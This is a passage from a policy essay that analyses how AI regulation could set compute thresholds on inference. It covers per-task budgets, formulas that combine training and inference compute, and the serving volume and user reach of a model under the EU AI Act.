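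Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a much more drastic rule. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, written in his own name, he wants governments to ban any model that exceeds either 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in inference. The ban would last until an international agreement lifted the cap.

The second limit is on speed, so it doesn't restrict the total compute a system can use over time. At exactly 10^20 FLOP per second, a system would perform 8.6 × 10^24 operations in a day, almost as many as the EU's training threshold. It would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed. One agent that writes 50 tokens a second on a model with 100 billion active parameters runs at 10^13 FLOP per second, a ten-millionth of the limit. It could work on the same problem for a year and perform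 3 × 10^20 operations without getting closer to the limit.

A speed limit suits Aguirre's main worry, which is that people will lose control of systems that think much faster than they do. He compares the person in charge to a chief executive whose staff works a hundred times faster than the executive. A speed limit doesn't help a regulator who wants to know what an agent can achieve by working for a long time with a large compute budget.

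Aguirre's way of estimating speed can also count many separate tasks as one. He defines speed as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a model running steadily, he approximates this by the speed of the whole cluster of chips. That works if the cluster is working on one problem. If it is answering many users' questions at once, the approximation counts all of that compute as if it went to a single task, so a popular chatbot could reach the cap without using an unusual amount of compute on any one question.

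Aguirre means a speed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes compute thresholds as "often measured with floating-point operations per second", but its examples, 10^25 and 10^26, are total numbers of operations, since running at 10^25 operations per second would take 32 billion A100s.

### How small a task is

The table uses a model with 100 billion active parameters, which needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The last column shows how many such tasks would add up to the EU's training threshold.

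| Task | Tokens | FLOP | Tasks needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot answer | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 | 50 billion |
| Long reasoning or a short agent job | 1 million | 2 × 10^17 | 50 million |
| Long agent job | 100 million | 2 × 10^19 | 500,000 |
| A hundred agents, 100 million tokens each | 10 billion | 2 × 10^21 | 5,000 |

If lawmakers applied the training threshold of 10^25 FLOP to single tasks, no task in the table would come close to it. Even the hundred agents use only a five-thousandth of that amount.

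One existing proposal has this problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* suggests that cloud companies could report an inference job to regulators when its compute exceeds some threshold above the compute used to train the model, unless the customer is trusted or has authorisation. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a customer would have to run at least half a million of the long agent jobs before the cloud company reported anything. The essay concedes that dangerous uses may not need extraordinary amounts of compute, in which case they wouldn't stand out from safe ones.

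A per-task threshold therefore has to be much lower, and it needs its own justification. In the hacking tests, success was still rising at 50 million tokens, which take 10^19 FLOP on the model in the table, so a regulator worried about hacking might start with a threshold of 10^19 FLOP.

A threshold of 10^19 FLOP would be much stricter for large models than for small ones, because a small model uses fewer operations per token. According to Ruiloba Portilla, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters and gpt-oss-20b has 3.6 billion.

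| Model | Active parameters | Tokens allowed per task below 10^19 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 12 million |
| Model in the previous table | 100 billion | 50 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 980 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | 1.4 billion |

Training thresholds miss small models that reason at length, and a per-task threshold could miss them too. With gpt-oss-120b, someone could use almost twenty times as many tokens as AISI's largest budget without crossing the per-task threshold.

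Measuring the budget relative to the model avoids this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the paper in which Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways around training thresholds, compares "inference compute per request" with a "compute-optimal" level that depends on the model's training. Under the usual recipe, developers increase a model's parameters and its training data together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute C is then 6 × P × 20P, or 120P², and the cost of running the model for one token is

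2P = 2 × √(C / 120) ≈ 0.18 × √C

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, this gives 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP, which fits the paper's rounded figure of 10^11. The paper treats an increase to 10^14 as three orders of magnitude above the optimal level. However, its baseline is the compute used for a single token, even though it defines inference compute per request. An ordinary 1,000-token answer already uses three orders of magnitude more compute than that baseline.

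Dividing a task's compute by the model's compute per token gives the number of tokens, so a relative threshold is a limit on tokens. A limit of 50 million tokens would be the same for gpt-oss-120b as for Llama, and it would be easy to understand. But a token from a large model usually reflects more ability than one from a small model, so the limit would treat very unequal tasks alike.

No single threshold will suit every subject or stay suitable for long. On HealthBench, hundreds of times the usual budget made almost no difference to scores. Newer models can usually make use of larger budgets, though Ruiloba Portilla finds that in most half-year periods the model that used the most tokens didn't have the highest score. Small differences in budget can matter too. According to Goemans and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by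 using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Better models may also need less compute per task. On AISI's longest standard tasks, a twentieth of the 50-million threshold was nearly always enough for two of the newest models. A company can use a per-task threshold to identify when its existing tests no longer cover what it is selling, but staying below the threshold doesn't show that a model is safe.

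### What counts as one task

For a chatbot, one message and its answer make a reasonable task. If the model writes ten drafts and shows the user the best one, the compute for all ten should count toward the task, because together they produced the answer. A whole conversation is a worse unit, since people keep conversations open for months and change the subject.

A task is harder to define for a coding agent. An engineer might tell an agent on Monday to move her company's software to a new database. The agent makes thousands of calls, hands parts of the job to subagents and finishes on Thursday. If each call counts as a task, none of them comes near the threshold.

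Aguirre's accounting rules suggest a better boundary. He counts every computation that could have changed an output, including the work of other models whose output fed into it. He stops tracing back where a person "has provided a significant change to the input". His total includes the models' training, which a per-task rule would leave out. For the engineer's job, the rest of his definition would count the subagents' work and the failed attempts that the agent learned from, back to Monday's instruction.

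Much then depends on what counts as "significant". If the engineer reviews the work on Tuesday and tells the agent to carry on, the count should continue. If she rejects the design and describes a different one, a new task has arguably begun, even though the agent keeps much of Monday's code. A company could also make its agent ask for a small decision every hour to keep restarting the count, so a rule would have to say that such decisions don't restart it. Some agents never finish, such as one that watches a company's servers for break-ins. For these, the rule would need to count the compute used over a fixed period, such as a week.

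A regulator could instead add up the compute that one account uses in a week across all tasks. This is simpler, and it stops users from evading the threshold by splitting a large job into small ones, unless they also open many accounts, which Ansari lists among the threats to inference rules. But a large customer's total can be high even when every task is small. If a bank's 20,000 employees each use 2,500 tokens on routine questions, the bank reaches 50 million tokens although no one has given the model a hard problem. Account totals are therefore more useful for detecting split tasks than for defining a task.

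For an openly released model, the lack of anyone to apply the definition of a task is a bigger problem than the definition itself. If someone runs the model on their own computer and works on one problem for a month, only they know when the task began.

### Which budget counts

A rule could look at the budget people typically use, the highest one a company offers, or the highest one that is technically possible.

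The typical compute spent per task is the least useful basis for a threshold. A chatbot's average answer may take 1,000 tokens even if the chatbot has a research mode that takes ten million, and someone planning an attack would choose the research mode. The average would also fall if the chatbot attracted more casual users, even though the model's abilities would be the same.

The highest possible budget has the opposite problem, because almost any model can run in a loop for as long as someone pays. According to Ansari's survey of providers' published limits, Anthropic's highest standard tier allows up to 10 million input tokens a minute, or 14.4 billion a day. Processing a day's worth of tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. If this counted as the model's budget, nearly every commercial model would cross the threshold, so it would not distinguish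 between them.

That leaves the highest budget the company offers, which is what Caparelli Piochi wants providers to declare. The company knows this figure before release, and a regulator can check it by buying the product and choosing the maximum setting. This measure works well for a chatbot with fixed modes, and it also works for a coding agent if the company limits each job's running time or cost.

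Many developers, however, also sell access to their models by the token and let customers build their own agents. These developers may limit each call and the number of tokens per minute but not the total for a task, so the highest budget they offer is again the highest one possible. A regulator could require a default limit per task, which customers could ask to have raised. The developer would then need to link the calls that belong to the same task, and some customers would object to identifying them.

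For an openly released model, nobody offers a budget. Goemans and colleagues think it is becoming harder to find the absolute limit of a model's abilities, and that developers are increasingly asking a narrower question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" Using that question, a developer could test an open model with the budget of, for example, a criminal group that has $1,000 to spend. At AISI's average of about $10 for 50 million tokens, that buys about 5 billion tokens.

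Even testing with a large compute budget may not show everything a model can do, because people can find better ways to use the compute after release. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique called recursive self-aggregation, which raised a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to the level of larger reasoning models such as o3-mini on its high setting. A developer who tested the Qwen model with a large budget but without this technique would have underestimated its capabilities.

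### Who should have the duty

The developer is best placed to test the model, because it has the expertise and can do so before release. The host controls the budget and can count the tokens. The user knows what the task is for. As Ansari points out, these are often three different parties, whereas a training threshold involves only one.

For most chatbots, the same company develops and runs the model, so it is easy to choose which company to regulate. But a coding agent may come from a smaller firm that rents access to another company's model. Goemans and colleagues think that if such a product is much more capable than the underlying model, its provider is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risk. They also admit that regulators would struggle to identify the relevant firms among the many that build on these models.

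A rule could divide the testing by requiring the developer to test up to a stated per-task compute budget and publish that budget. Any company that offers the model with a larger budget would have to run its own tests or get the developer to extend the original ones. A small firm that stays within the tested budget would not have to test, provided that its software doesn't make the agent much more capable in other ways. The rule would also cover companies that host open models commercially.

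*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis et al., 2026) shows that providers of hosted models can make more money by using more compute on an answer, even when this hardly improves it. A company that charges by the token may therefore cross a per-task threshold to sell more tokens, without its product having become any more dangerous. This makes the threshold a weaker sign of ability, but it is also a reason to put the duty on the company, which profits from the extra compute.

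Placing the duty on users makes little sense because most of them don't choose the budget directly or know how many parameters the model has, and a regulator couldn't supervise millions of them. Aguirre likewise applies his caps to those who create or host models and exempts end users. If users are exempt, no one has a duty when someone runs an open model at home, so the only real opportunity to act comes before the developer releases the model.

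### What crossing the line should require

The duty could apply each time a task crosses the threshold, or only once, when a company first offers a compute budget that large. If a host handles 100 million tasks a day and one in 10,000 crosses the threshold, reporting each one would mean 10,000 reports a day, most of them about ordinary software projects. A one-time duty avoids this. It also partly answers Ord's early objection that such a rule would regulate the use of a model rather than the model itself, because it would apply to a product the company has designed, whether or not a given customer uses the full budget.

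Testing is the most natural requirement, and it needn't cost much. A hundred hacking tasks with ten attempts each, at 50 million tokens per attempt, would take 10^22 FLOP on the 100-billion-parameter model, which is 0.1% of the EU training threshold. At AISI's average price, this would cost about $10,000, not counting the staff who design the tasks and study the results. Time may be a bigger constraint, because even though attempts can run in parallel, a full test of a product that lets an agent work for two weeks takes at least two weeks.

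The company could then send the regulator the results and the compute budget it used. Logging the model's reasoning, as Caparelli Piochi proposes, makes more sense for a few high-risk uses than for every task above the threshold. The log of a single 100-million-token task could be about 75 million words long, so auditors would need software to search it.

Aguirre would attach much heavier consequences to his numbers. Besides the ban above the caps, he would hold developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems liable for harm without proof of fault. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their training compute and maximum inference speed are both below a lower threshold, at least a factor of ten under the caps. A threshold used to assign liability for a disaster has to be far more accurate than one used to require another test, and the evidence on per-task compute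 isn't good enough to set one for liability.

For an open model, the developer should run the tests before release, because it can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. The model card, the document that describes a model to its users, could state the largest compute budget tested and the tools the model had during testing. A company that later hosts the model would then know when it was offering more compute or other tools than the developer had tested.

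## Could training and inference compute be combined in one formula?

A law could combine training and inference compute in one formula, but it would have to convert inference compute into the amount of training compute that would bring the same improvement. The conversion rate varies so much between tasks that the same model can fall above both the European and American thresholds, between them, or below both.

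### Why simple addition fails

An agent job of 100 million tokens takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters. If training the model took 10^25 FLOP, adding the two gives 1.000002 × 10^25 FLOP. That increase is too small to matter for any threshold, even if the model did something in the long job that it could never do in a short answer.

Adding up all the inference a model ever performs gives a much larger number. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the total for a model with P parameters as

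total compute ≈ 6 × P × D_tr + 2 × P × D_inf

where D_tr is the number of training tokens and D_inf the number of tokens the developer expects the model to process in its lifetime. This sum helps a developer choose an economical model size, but it doesn't track ability. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and another 10^26 to run. Running twice as many copies doubles the output and raises the total from 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, but each copy is exactly as capable as before.

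The formula therefore has to multiply. If extra inference improves a model's results as much as a hundredfold increase in training would, the model should count as if it had a hundred times its training compute:

training equivalent = training compute × 10^g

Here g is the gain from inference, in orders of magnitude of training compute. Finding g is the hard part, and two papers suggest ways to estimate it.

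### Converting the excess

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos convert inference compute into equivalent training compute, but only the part above a "compute-optimal" level, which they derive from the model's training compute. A model would count as crossing a threshold if the converted excess raised its training compute above that threshold. An excess of two to three orders of magnitude is equivalent to about two orders of magnitude more training compute. A larger excess usually brings no further gains, except in mathematics and coding, where five to six orders of magnitude are equivalent to three to four more of training compute.

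The rule takes these rates from a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson but applies them more broadly. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the first rate only on tasks that involve sequential reasoning or break down into easier parts, and they expected a smaller saving on most language tasks.

Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate the rule with a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, whose compute-optimal inference level is about 10^11, but whose developer uses 10^15. They call this an excess of three orders of magnitude, convert it to two orders of training compute, and arrive at 10^26 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. But going from 10^11 to 10^15 is an increase of four orders. For general tasks, the error doesn't change the result, because they say the gains have already levelled off at about two orders of training compute. For mathematics or coding, four orders falls between the two rates they give,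 so the rule can't be used to convert it.

The baseline of 10^11 FLOP causes more trouble, because such a model uses roughly that much for a single token. An ordinary 1,000-token answer uses about 1,000 times as much. Taken literally, the rule would therefore multiply almost every model's training compute by 100. Any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, would then cross the EU threshold.

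The baseline also favors small models, because developers now train them on far more text than the compute-optimal recipe prescribes. For a model with the training compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the recipe implies about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per generated token. The real model uses about 10^10, so it could generate 40 times as many tokens as the baseline assumes before any of its inference compute counted as excess. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that compute-optimality is a somewhat artificial standard and that most models deviate from it.

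A better baseline would be a short answer from the same model, for example 1,000 tokens without long reasoning. A thousandfold excess would then mean a million tokens. The law would have to fix the length of the short answer, because if it used the model's default setting, a company could make long reasoning the default and the excess would disappear.

### Adding the logarithms

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a weighted sum of logarithms:

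C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

Training compute (C_tr) and inference compute (C_inf) could be combined in the score a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf), where a and b are weights and the logarithms are base 10. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, log(C_tr) is 25. A tenfold increase in training compute, or one order of magnitude (OOM), raises the score by a, and the same increase in inference compute raises it by b, so one OOM of inference counts as much as b/a OOMs of training. If b is half of a, inference compute must increase a hundredfold to match a tenfold increase in training compute.

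The paper calls this measure "straightforward, albeit imperfect" and gives no values for the weights. Ord's rule of thumb implies that b is between 0.5 and 1 times a. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate, 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, implies that b is about 0.7 times a.

The current thresholds don't work on this scale. With a = 1 and b = 0.7, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP on an answer scores 25 + 0.7 × 14.3, or about 35. To keep the thresholds, a legislature could measure inference relative to a baseline:

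log(training equivalent) = log(C_tr) + r × log(C_inf / C_base)

where r is b divided by a, and C_base is the compute for the standard short answer. A model that uses only the baseline amount keeps its ordinary training figure, so 10^25 and 10^26 still mean what they mean now. In this form, the formula is also the Pistillo and Villalobos rule with a constant rate in place of their steps.

C_inf has to be the compute spent on one task if the formula is to measure capability. Earlier in their paper, however, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues define inference compute as a sum over all tasks. If C_inf meant that sum, a hundredfold increase in customers would count as much as a 25-fold increase in training compute (at r = 0.7), even though the model hadn't changed.

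### One model, three results

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1 used, and sells a setting that uses several hundred times the compute of a short answer. The gains in the table are assumed, but all are plausible given the evidence on similar tasks.

| Task | Gain, in orders of magnitude | Training equivalent (FLOP) | EU threshold (10^25) | US state threshold (10^26) |
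| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming with automatic tests | 2 | 3 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Science exam questions | 1 | 3 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Recalling specific facts | 0 | 3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

The company has one model and one maximum setting, but the formula gives three values, the highest a hundred times the lowest. A law that attaches duties to the model needs a single value, so someone has to choose the task.

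Even for a chosen task, estimates of the exchange rate between inference and training compute can be too rough to show whether a model passes a threshold. By Ord's rule of thumb, a 100-fold increase in inference is equivalent to a 10- to 100-fold increase in pre-training. For this model, that gives anything from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so we can't tell from the rule whether the model passes the American threshold.

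### Whose tasks set the rate?

If the law is meant to catch dangerous abilities, there is a good argument for using the task with the largest gain from inference, because someone planning a cyberattack cares how well the model hacks, not how well it does on average. But if inference can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training on the tasks where it helps most, the EU threshold effectively falls to between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP for any model run with enough inference. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that hundreds of models exceed 10^23 FLOP and even more exceed 10^22, which would make it hard for regulators to monitor how much inference each one uses.

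Averaging over a set of tests would give a more moderate value. The average gain for the three tasks in the table is one order of magnitude, so the model would count as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But the result would depend on who chooses the tests. If one of four tests showed a gain of two orders of magnitude and the others showed none, the average would be half an order, and the model would count as 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold.

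A third option is to give the model a separate value for each kind of risk, such as hacking or biological weapons, and attach only the relevant duties to each. President Biden's executive order did something similar by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But that threshold depended on the training data, which a developer knows in advance, while a separate value for hacking would depend on tests of the finished model.

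The rate also depends on the model and on how it uses the extra compute. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that researchers have studied only a few ways of using inference compute, and that others may scale differently. It also points out that an agent can store the results of one run for another agent to use later. Suppose one agent uses 10^19 FLOP to find a flaw in a program and saves its notes, and a second agent uses them to complete an attack with 10^16 FLOP. A formula applied only to the second run would miss nearly all the compute behind the attack.

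The same paper notes that agents that learn continuously blur the line between inference and training. If a developer trains a model on an agent's notes, a regulator might count the compute that produced the notes as training compute, then convert it and count it again as inference. The law would need to say that each operation counts only once.

### When gains level off

The logarithmic formula puts no upper limit on the combined figure. At r = 0.7, a millionfold increase in inference compute would raise that figure for the model in the table from 3 × 10^24 to about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, far above any threshold in current law.

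The theory elsewhere in Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' paper shows why this can't be right. It allows for tasks a model can never solve, so if a model can never solve 20% of the tasks, no number of attempts will raise its score above 80%. Majority voting can level off at an even lower score. One of their examples has two questions, each with two possible answers. The model is usually right on one and usually wrong on the other, so its average score settles at 50% however many votes it takes.

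The formula therefore needs a cap on g. Epoch AI says training and inference can often replace each other only within a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that. Villalobos and Atkinson thought combined techniques could save up to about two to three orders of magnitude. With a cap of two, the model in the table could not exceed 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The cap would have to be higher for tasks where the model can check its answers with little compute, so choosing it raises the same question of whose tasks to use.

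The rate can also change before a model reaches the cap. For the Hex-playing agents mentioned earlier, Villalobos and Atkinson fitted a combined formula in which training compute and search each improve play along an S-shaped curve:

playing strength = E + S(log training compute) + S(log search steps)

E is a constant, and each S has its own shape. For the weak agents, 40 times as much search could replace a tenfold increase in training, which gives an r of about 0.6. For the strong agents, 13 times as much search could replace a 40-fold increase, so r rose to nearly 1.5.

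The Hex result shows that a formula that accounts for levelling off can fit real data. But it covers only one game, one search method and agents that all followed the same recipe for size and training. A general-purpose model would need a similar curve for each kind of task, and most of those curves don't exist.

### Keeping the rate up to date

A regulator would have to revise the cap as models become able to use more compute. It would also have to keep measuring r, because Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in the gain per token that would let it schedule the revisions.

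Small revisions to r could change a model's legal status. With a hundredfold increase in inference and r = 0.7, the model in the table counts as 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator raises r to 0.8, the unchanged model counts as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and passes the American threshold. The law could apply the value of r in force when a model is released, but then the developers of two identical models released a week apart could have different duties.

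Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators check even a simple training threshold at least every couple of months. With a combined formula, regulators would also need to check the rate, cap and baseline.

The rate is also hard to estimate because it may depend on the kind of training. Ord observed that in OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics test from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. By contrast, under Ord's rule of thumb for pre-training, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth at most a hundredfold increase in training. The laws add pre-training and reinforcement learning together, so a formula would have to specify which of them its "training equivalent"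 refers to. Epoch AI calls the observation interesting but hard to draw strong conclusions from. The charts have few data points and no numbers on their compute axes, and the slopes of such curves are often sensitive to details.

Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for reasoning models also overstates the gain from inference, because longer thinking accounted for only a factor of about three and the rest came from training. Using the full tenfold gain puts the example model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, while using only the gain from inference puts it at 9 × 10^24, just below.

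### The case for a rough formula

Pistillo and Villalobos call their example "purely illustrative" and say that the equivalence between training and inference compute could vary by task. They want more research, because the current estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. They also think the problem may turn out smaller than expected, since heavy inference makes every use of a model more expensive, which gives developers a reason to avoid it.

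Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue that leaving inference out can make policymakers underestimate a model's capabilities, so a rough combined measure is better than none. This argument has some force if crossing the threshold leads only to further testing, because after an overestimate the company only has to run an evaluation it didn't need. But the conversion rate can be off by a factor of ten, which is as large as the gap between the EU and US thresholds. By comparison, the standard formula for training compute was off by about 6% on Llama 3.1 405B.

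A cruder approach uses one fixed conversion for all reasoning models. In his early essay, Ord suggested keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. This amounts to setting g at 2 for every such model. The lower threshold would cover the model in the table however its customers used it, and nobody would have to measure a rate for each task. A regulator would still have to decide which models qualify, and the rule would cover some models that long reasoning hardly improves.

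Heim and Koessler mention a similar adjustment, in which regulators add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude to allow for future improvements after pre-training. With this buffer, the EU threshold would also cover the model in the table. Heim and Koessler didn't think such improvements would let a model match models pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

### Effective compute

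Researchers already use a related adjustment, called effective compute, to account for better training methods. According to Heim and Koessler, it describes how much more training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without those improvements. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP and newer methods to train a model that performs as well as an older design trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The new model has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, four times its actual training compute.

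A combined formula predicts performance from compute, whereas effective compute is estimated from measured performance. If testers let a model reason at length, its effective compute will therefore also include the benefit of inference, without a separate conversion rate. But the testers have to decide how much reasoning to allow. Heim and Koessler note that researchers haven't agreed on which prompting techniques to permit in these tests, including chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

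A combined formula would also depend on how performance is measured. Prediction error changes smoothly as training compute grows and is fairly easy to measure. But testers measure it one token at a time on existing text, so it stays the same however long the model reasons before answering a question. Tests of particular abilities capture the benefit of reasoning and are closer to the risks a regulator cares about. However, their scores can jump suddenly, and a developer could design a model to do badly on these tests.

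Heim and Koessler consider effective compute highly promising, and suggest that with a standard set of tests it might one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. But they advise regulators not to use it yet, because outsiders would need confidential information to check it and publishing it could reveal a company's technical progress to rivals. They think companies could already use it internally, for instance to decide when to run safety tests during training.

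A combined formula would need much of the same testing. To find g for a particular model, someone has to run it on the chosen tasks with both short and long reasoning, and compare the scores with those of models that had more training. The regulator would then know how well the model performs and could base legal duties directly on the scores. Converting them into FLOP would mainly help fit the result into laws that already use FLOP thresholds.

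## Could total serving volume trigger obligations?

A law could place duties on a model once the total compute used to run it passes a set amount in a given period, such as a month. That total rises with the model's popularity and the amount of work its agents do, but it doesn't measure how capable any one copy is. For publicly sold models, a regulator who cares about reach should count users instead. Total compute is more useful inside the company that built the model, where thousands of agents may be working and there are few users to count.

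None of the training-compute regimes that Ansari surveyed attaches a duty to inference. The closest proposal, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, is to count all the compute used to develop and deploy a model when deciding whether it is a frontier model. The essay's reason is that large amounts of compute are "a reasonably reliable source of capabilities improvements". That may be true of compute spent on training or on one hard problem, but not of the total spent on millions of separate conversations.

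### What the total could indicate

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters processes 100 trillion tokens in a month. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the running total passes 10^25 in about two weeks. That volume could come from 500 million people using 200,000 tokens each, or from about 770,000 agents each processing 50 tokens a second continuously.

With 500 million users, the total gives some indication of how many people a fault would reach. Every copy of the model has the same parameters, so if it tends to give bad advice about a common medicine, it may give that advice to anyone who asks. The total is more an indication of how much work the model can do when it comes from 770,000 agents, which could search far more programs for security flaws than a single agent could, even if they all belonged to one customer.

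As with repeated sampling, a large population of agents can solve problems that a single copy usually fails to solve. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* points out that the agents could belong to several parties. Having more agents only helps in this way if they are working on the same problem, and the monthly total doesn't show whether they are.

None of this changes what one copy can do. Ord says current thresholds are meant to separate AI systems that could be dangerous from those that can't be. A threshold on total compute would class the model in the example as safe at release and potentially dangerous two weeks later, although nobody had changed it.

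### The EU's criterion of reach

The AI Act already takes popularity into account, but it counts users. When the Commission considers designating a model as a systemic risk, it must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, quotes the two that concern reach. Under point (f), the Commission asks whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. It must presume so once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Point (g) is the number of registered end users, with no threshold.

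The presumption at 10,000 business users has much less legal effect than the one at 10^25 FLOP, because it settles only one of the criteria and the Commission still has to assess the model overall. It is also fairly easy to meet, because the model only has to be available to the businesses, not used by them. For comparison, Google's chief executive said in *I/O 2026* that over 8.5 million developers were building with the company's models each month (Pichai, 2026), though that figure is worldwide and not all of them are businesses.

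It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a weak model as posing systemic risk just because it is popular. Under Recital 111, a model can qualify through either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact due to its reach. However, the binding text of Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, so a weak model's provider would have grounds to challenge a designation based on reach alone.

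According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, thresholds could take into account the number of users a model may affect, and the criteria for designation include a model's "level of autonomy and scalability". Even without a new threshold, the Commission could therefore consider how many agents a company can run at once.

### How the study would measure reach

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. A person typing into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote does not. The study proposes three monthly figures for each model:

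- registered users who send more than a set number of requests through an app or website
- internet addresses that do the same without registering
- users who send more than a set number of requests through an API, the interface that lets other software call the model.

The minimum number of requests should be more than one, to exclude people who try the model only once. Whoever makes the model available would report the figures, and the regulator would add them up across companies. An API customer may be a firm whose own app has a million users, so the firm would report those users itself. Röttger and colleagues expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would become relevant to a model's systemic risk only at millions of users.

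They don't consider compute or tokens as a measure. They reject counting API calls because a single user may make many, and the same objection applies to tokens and FLOP. They also reject downloads, news coverage and surveys. Most people don't know which version of a model they are using, so a survey couldn't produce a figure for each model.

Röttger and colleagues are concerned mainly with risks from bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one side of a political question has little effect on any one user, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it, even if the model isn't advanced. The researchers think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they are almost certain that its milder harms are already occurring. They don't decide whether the EU should use reach as a criterion, since doing so could extend the rules to more providers and draw attention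 away from the most capable models.

Counting users would miss most of what a population of agents does, because a customer who runs 50,000 agents from one account counts as one user. Total inference compute would include the agents' work, but also a lot of activity that gives no cause for concern.

### A popular, weak model

Suppose a translation model with one billion parameters processes a quadrillion (10^15) tokens each month. This takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP a month, so the model's total reaches 10^25 after five months. Even a billion users would each have to translate a million tokens a month to produce that volume, so much of it would probably come from software that translates web pages and subtitles automatically. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people use the model directly, as well as of how capable it is.

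A model that only translates probably isn't general-purpose under the AI Act, so an EU rule might exclude it. But a small, simple chatbot with the same traffic would have the same total serving volume. Many of the duties for systemic-risk models would also do little good for models like these. Röttger and colleagues note that red-teaming a model and protecting its parameters from theft are mainly relevant to dangerous capabilities. For a popular translation model, it would make more sense to test whether it consistently mistranslates medical instructions.

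Whether either model crosses the threshold depends on the period over which the law adds up the compute.

| Period for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Model with 100 billion parameters, 100 trillion tokens a month | Translation model with 1 billion parameters, 1 quadrillion tokens a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 6.7 × 10^23, below | 6.7 × 10^22, below |
| One month | 2 × 10^25, above | 2 × 10^24, below |
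| One year | 2.4 × 10^26, above | 2.4 × 10^25, above |
| Since release | Above after two weeks | Above after five months |

A law can add up all the compute used in training because training ends, but serving continues for as long as people want the model. If the count starts on the day of release, any model that stays in use long enough will cross the threshold, while a provider that replaces its model every few months will restart the count each time.

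A fixed period avoids this, but it turns the threshold into a limit on average computing speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 12,000 Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed for a month, or about 1,000 for a year. Choosing between a month and a year therefore means deciding how large a serving operation the law should cover, which can't be determined from the model itself.

The total also changes for reasons that have little to do with how many people the model reaches. If the provider of the 100-billion-parameter model moves all its customers to a 10-billion-parameter model, the total falls by 90%, but a fault still affects the same number of people. If the provider instead has the original model use ten times as many reasoning tokens before each answer, the total rises tenfold even with no new users.

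### Google's published volume

Pichai said in May 2026 that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products and services. He gave no breakdown by model, and the FLOP total depends on model size. The table shows the total for three possible average model sizes. It leaves out the compute used for attention and assumes that Google computes every token from scratch.

| Average active parameters | FLOP per month | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
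| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 6.4 × 10^24 | 47 days |
| 10 billion | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5 days |
| 100 billion | 6.4 × 10^26 | 11 hours |

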